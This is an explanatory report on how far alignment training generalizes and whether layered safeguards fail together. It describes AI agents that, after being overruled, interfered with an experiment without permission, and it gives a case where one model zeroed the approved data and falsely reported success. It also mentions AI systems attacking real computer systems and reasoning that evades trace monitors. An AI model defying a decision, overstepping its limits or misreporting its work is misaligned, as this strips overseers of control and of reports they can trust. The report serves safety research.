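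Other training has carried over less well. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AIs and another on documents about misaligned AIs, then trained both to reason. The two versions had similar alignment scores on realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic's documents and stories had lasting effects, but the companies used different texts, models and tests, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

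The summer 2026 tests show how models that had done well on older tests behaved in new situations. In one scenario, an AI agent working on a research project at a fictional AI laboratory had objected that the next experiment might leave a model unable to report that it no longer consented. The project lead had overruled the agent. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. The table shows how often seven of the models interfered with the experiment without permission.

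| Model | Hid the interference | Told the team about it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

In one run, Gemini replaced the approved data with zeros, so the training job had no real effect, and then reported that the job had succeeded. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked direct questions about the run.

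Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not in the table, interfered openly in 11 runs. Together, the five Claude models, all trained with Anthropic's newer methods, interfered openly in 39 of 100 runs and never hid their interference. They were honest with the team but often didn't accept its decision. It is unclear whether the training caused their honesty, because models from other companies, such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, never hid their interference either.

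Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and refined this scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates do not show how often models misbehave in normal use or which model is safest. Gemini's output also included a comment that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a behaviour, since a model that never hid its interference in those runs could still do so up to 16% of the time.

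In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update, which describes the work of Anthropic's interpretability team in studying what happens inside models, also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

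Lindsey's statement came seven months after Anthropic published its success with ethical advice, but the two are compatible. Some training carries over to very different settings, but much of it does not, and developers can't yet reliably predict which will. They still have to test each new setting. Teaching principles is a good way to improve conduct in situations that training didn't cover, but the evidence does not support relying on it alone. evhub (2025) takes a similar view of the wider problem in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judging most current models "pretty well aligned" while remaining very worried about future ones.

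### Whether imperfect safeguards add up

A developer can combine training with filters, monitors and limits on what tools may do. If three safeguards each miss 10% of misconduct, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But some kinds of misconduct may get past all of them for the same reason. If c is the share that does, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the shares of the remaining cases that each safeguard misses independently, then

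p(all miss) = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Suppose 5% of cases get past all three of a system's safeguards, and each safeguard independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each safeguard alone misses about 10% of cases, but together they miss just over 5%, about 50 times as many as if all their misses were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard that misses the same 5% can't bring the figure below 5%.

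To try to prevent blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model to choose good examples for Claude. The results were worse than with a simpler filter that only removed misconduct. They believe the reward model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good conduct in those situations.

Several monitors that read the same reasoning trace can also fail together. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor. Adding more monitors that read the trace would not catch reasoning that never appears there. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity, which might catch what the others miss.

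*Returning to ARC* makes a more pessimistic forecast about future systems. Methods for preventing malicious behaviour may stop working once people can no longer recognise it, even when somebody points it out. The essay argues that this breakdown "seems highly correlated across different methods" and that all of them might fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, but accepts that nobody knows when this would happen.

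Combining safeguards can still help considerably. When Nawal and colleagues added a filter that checked the models' answers, 5.1% of responses were harmful with retrieval and 3.6% without it. Having the model fetch the page before it received the harmful request cut that gap from 1.5 percentage points to 0.7. The filter also wrongly flagged between 21% and 25% of acceptable answers.

Safeguards are less likely to fail together when they depend on different things. In the run where Gemini replaced the data with zeros, the training software loaded the replacement file without checking that it matched the approved one. Comparing the two files would have caught the change, whatever Gemini's reasons for making it. The project lead's questions exposed the change, but only because Gemini answered them truthfully.
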